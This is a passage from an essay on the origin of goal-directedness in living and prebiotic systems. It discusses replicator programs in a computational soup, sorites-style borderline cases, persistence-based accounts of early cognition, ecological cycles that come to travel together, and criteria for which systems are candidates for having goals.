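The byte 64 helps because it can set the program's two read-and-write positions exactly one string apart. A suitable mix of random bytes is therefore a much better way to find a first replicator than interaction is. But a replicator can't spread without interaction. Knierim and colleagues also restricted the copying that combines pieces of code in the soup. Replicators still appeared, but the restrictions stopped them from taking over.

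Even with a complete record of a run, "when did replication begin?" could refer to the appearance of the first replicator or to the takeover by replicators. When the first replicator appears depends largely on chance, with the odds improving as the mix of bytes improves, and the steep change comes later, during the takeover.

The experiment is better evidence about abrupt change than about goals. *Evolving Symbiosis, from Barricelli's Legacy to Collective Intelligence* (2026) points out that the programs in the soup depend on a fixed interpreter, the software that carries out their instructions. The programs don't make or repair the interpreter, much as the RNA lineages don't make their ribosomes. A program that copies itself over its neighbor can change what the soup contains for thousands of epochs, but it doesn't maintain the conditions that let it run.

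### What borderline cases can prove

Intermediate cases raise an old puzzle. One grain of sand is not a heap, and adding a single grain never seems to turn a non-heap into a heap, so it seems that no amount of sand is a heap. The same reasoning appears to show that bacteria have no goals. A system whose parts don't help one another at all has no goal of its own, and making the parts a trillionth more helpful can't give it one, so no series of such changes can.

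But the reasoning works just as well in the other direction. We could start with a bacterium, weaken the dependence among its parts by tiny steps, and conclude that a mixture of unrelated molecules has a goal. The two conclusions can't both be true, so this kind of argument can't establish either. Philosophers disagree about where it goes wrong. Some think there is an exact boundary but nobody can know where it is, while others think a statement about a borderline case can be partly true, or neither true nor false. All of these views still allow clear cases at both ends.

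The replicator test marks a real difference between replicators and ordinary random programs, though its exact cutoff is a convention. It scores programs from 0 to 64 according to how many bytes survive repeated copying, and Knierim and colleagues count a score of at least 48 as replication. They call this cutoff somewhat arbitrary, but any cutoff from about 20 upward gives similar results, which suggests that few programs have intermediate scores. Some odd cases remain, such as programs that copy themselves into the wrong position.

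A large gap also separates today's simplest cells from the chemistry that laboratories can make. This doesn't show that goals appeared suddenly, because the systems in between may have died out, or perhaps nobody has built them yet. In Quanta Magazine's *Is Life Just Different?* (2026), the neuroscientist Kevin Mitchell objects to criteria that sort everything into agents and nonagents, because he doesn't think agency is all-or-none. Such criteria can still be useful for clear cases, as the replicator test shows.

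### Continuity through persistence

Pascal and Pross (2022), in *On the Chemical Origin of Biological Cognition*, argue that life and its chemical ancestors share a tendency toward more persistent forms. They compare living things to a water fountain, which keeps its shape while its water is constantly replaced, as long as a pump supplies energy. Chemists have made similar systems, including a gel that differs from the reaction's ordinary product and forms under a continual supply of energy and material. If the molecules in such a system also replicate, more persistent populations replace less persistent ones. Pascal and Pross regard natural selection as the biological name for this process.

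They also argue that cognition began in chemistry. Even bacteria take in information and act on it, and bacteria presumably evolved from chemical systems, so those systems must have had a rudimentary form of the same ability. This doesn't follow. Birds descend from wormlike animals that couldn't fly at all. Gradual evolution requires every ability to have precursors, but the precursors don't have to be weaker versions of it.

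Pascal and Pross further suggest that a system's dependence on its surroundings is the beginning of a mental state. But they deny that fountains or nonreplicating gels have any cognition, even though a fountain depends on its pump. Their account therefore relies mainly on replication to separate systems with some cognition from those with none. They describe the appearance of replicating systems that could evolve as a watershed, so their continuum has a definite beginning.

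### From ecosystems to organisms

In *The ecology–evolution continuum and the origin of life*, Baum, Peng and colleagues (2023) propose a continuum of evolution, not of goals. They treat a cell, a pond and a patch of reacting chemicals as the same kind of thing, a place where incoming food and energy sustain autocatalytic cycles. A pond's cycles include the life cycles of its species. A cycle usually needs a seed to start, such as one of its molecules or organisms, but it can then persist, so the cycles active in a place reflect what has arrived or formed there in the past.

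They think the main difference between an ecosystem and a cell is how their cycles spread. Species usually spread separately, so locusts can ruin one place and move on to another. When a cell divides, each daughter normally receives at least one member of every cycle, so the cycles succeed or fail together. This favors cooperation and suppresses cheaters.

Suppose a patch contains five cycles, and anything that drifts toward an empty patch has a 50 percent chance of arriving. If the seeds of all five drift separately, they all arrive 3 percent of the time. If two of them stick together, the chance is 6 percent, and if all five travel as a single package, it is 50 percent. Intermediate cases also occur in nature. Some lichens release packets that contain both their fungus and its alga, and genes sometimes move between bacteria without the rest of the genome.

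Okasha's unity of purpose could plausibly arise gradually in this way, because a cycle that always travels with its partners gains less by harming them. But most of the argument is conceptual, and nobody has observed the whole transition. Competition could also eliminate many of the cycles before they began to travel together. *Spatial structure supports diversity in prebiotic autocatalytic chemical ecosystems* (Plum, Kempes and colleagues, 2025) provides theoretical support for the idea that separation in space can help different cycles survive this competition.

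### Which systems are candidates for having goals?

In *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization*, Bourrat and Barron (2026) separate the question of whether something is even a candidate for having a goal from the question of whether describing it in terms of goals helps explain anything.

To answer the first question, they imagine moving the thing to a random place in its normal environment. If it can maintain itself there for a while and reproduce, it is a candidate. Free-living cells, most organisms and many insect colonies pass. A human gene fails because the cell copies it only as part of a longer piece of DNA. Most organs also fail because a surgeon would have to reconnect them.

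Retrotransposons are stretches of DNA that can copy themselves to other parts of the genome. Some encode the enzymes they need for this and pass the test. Others pass only if the first kind is there to supply the enzymes. The Tokyo RNAs are similar. In a droplet with ribosomes, a host can make its own replicase, but a parasite needs a host to supply it. A parasite is therefore also a candidate when it shares such a droplet with a host. The test can show that something is able to persist and multiply, but not that it cooperates with anything.

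Bourrat and Barron apply their test only to biological systems. Without this restriction, a fire in a dry field would seem to pass, because it would keep burning and spread wherever in the field someone started it. They leave open whether every candidate actually has a goal.

On the second question, they think descriptions in terms of goals are often useful but can mislead. A heart is not a candidate for having goals, but it is useful to say that it is for pumping blood. Biologists once thought that worker bees served their queen, and so missed that the workers collectively control her. The philosopher James DiFrisco is more skeptical. In Quanta Magazine, he accepts that natural selection has adapted organisms to achieve things, but says the claim that they devise their own goals can't be tested unless they can report their mental states. His objection is stronger against claims about choice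 than against the claim that a system's organization determines what it tends to preserve.

### If goals come in degrees, where do they stop?

If each step down from a bacterium is small, it is hard to see why every stable reaction would not have goals too. Gradualists could accept that conclusion, as the Brussels group nearly does, but then the word "goal" no longer helps us distinguish between systems. López-Díaz and Gershenson make a similar objection to treating stability as sufficient. A flame, a hurricane, a thermostat and a cell can all return to a recognizable state, but the standards for their persistence have different origins. The thermostat's standard, for example, comes from its user.

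Pascal and Pross would draw the line at replication. This excludes the fountain and carbon-14, but not X, which replicates by turning A into more X. A stricter rule could require inherited differences, which X lacks because it has only one form. That might be a reasonable rule for lineages, but it is too strict for individuals, because a bacterium that can no longer divide can still swim toward food.

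A better answer is that something that comes in degrees can also be absent, just as a person can have no income. For instance, the share of a system's recovery that depends on the system itself is zero for carbon-14. It is also zero for sugar spreading through tea, since nothing in the even mixture helps to produce it. On this measure, not every stable reaction has goals, though X and the candle flame still score above zero.

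Whether X and the flame have goals depends on how we combine self-maintenance with the ability to respond differently when conditions change. If we add the two scores, a high score for self-maintenance can make up for having no alternative responses, and the flame has a goal to some degree. If we multiply them, a zero on either makes the total zero, so the flame has no goal. Multiplication seems better because both properties are necessary, so having only one shouldn't count as having a goal even to a small degree. Multiplication also allows for degrees, since the autogen with a sensitive shell would have a little of both properties.

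The chemistry doesn't require us to multiply the scores, though. Someone who adds them may accept all the same facts about the flame and just use "goal" more broadly. Bourrat and Barron's second question can help here. Saying that X has the goal of remaining in its tank adds nothing to the two equations that describe it, but saying that a sensitive autogen opens its shell to reach substrate suggests an experiment. Researchers could surround the autogen with a molecule that sticks to the shell as substrate does but can't feed the catalysts. If the shell still broke, it would be responding to the molecule's shape, as *E. coli*'s receptors do.
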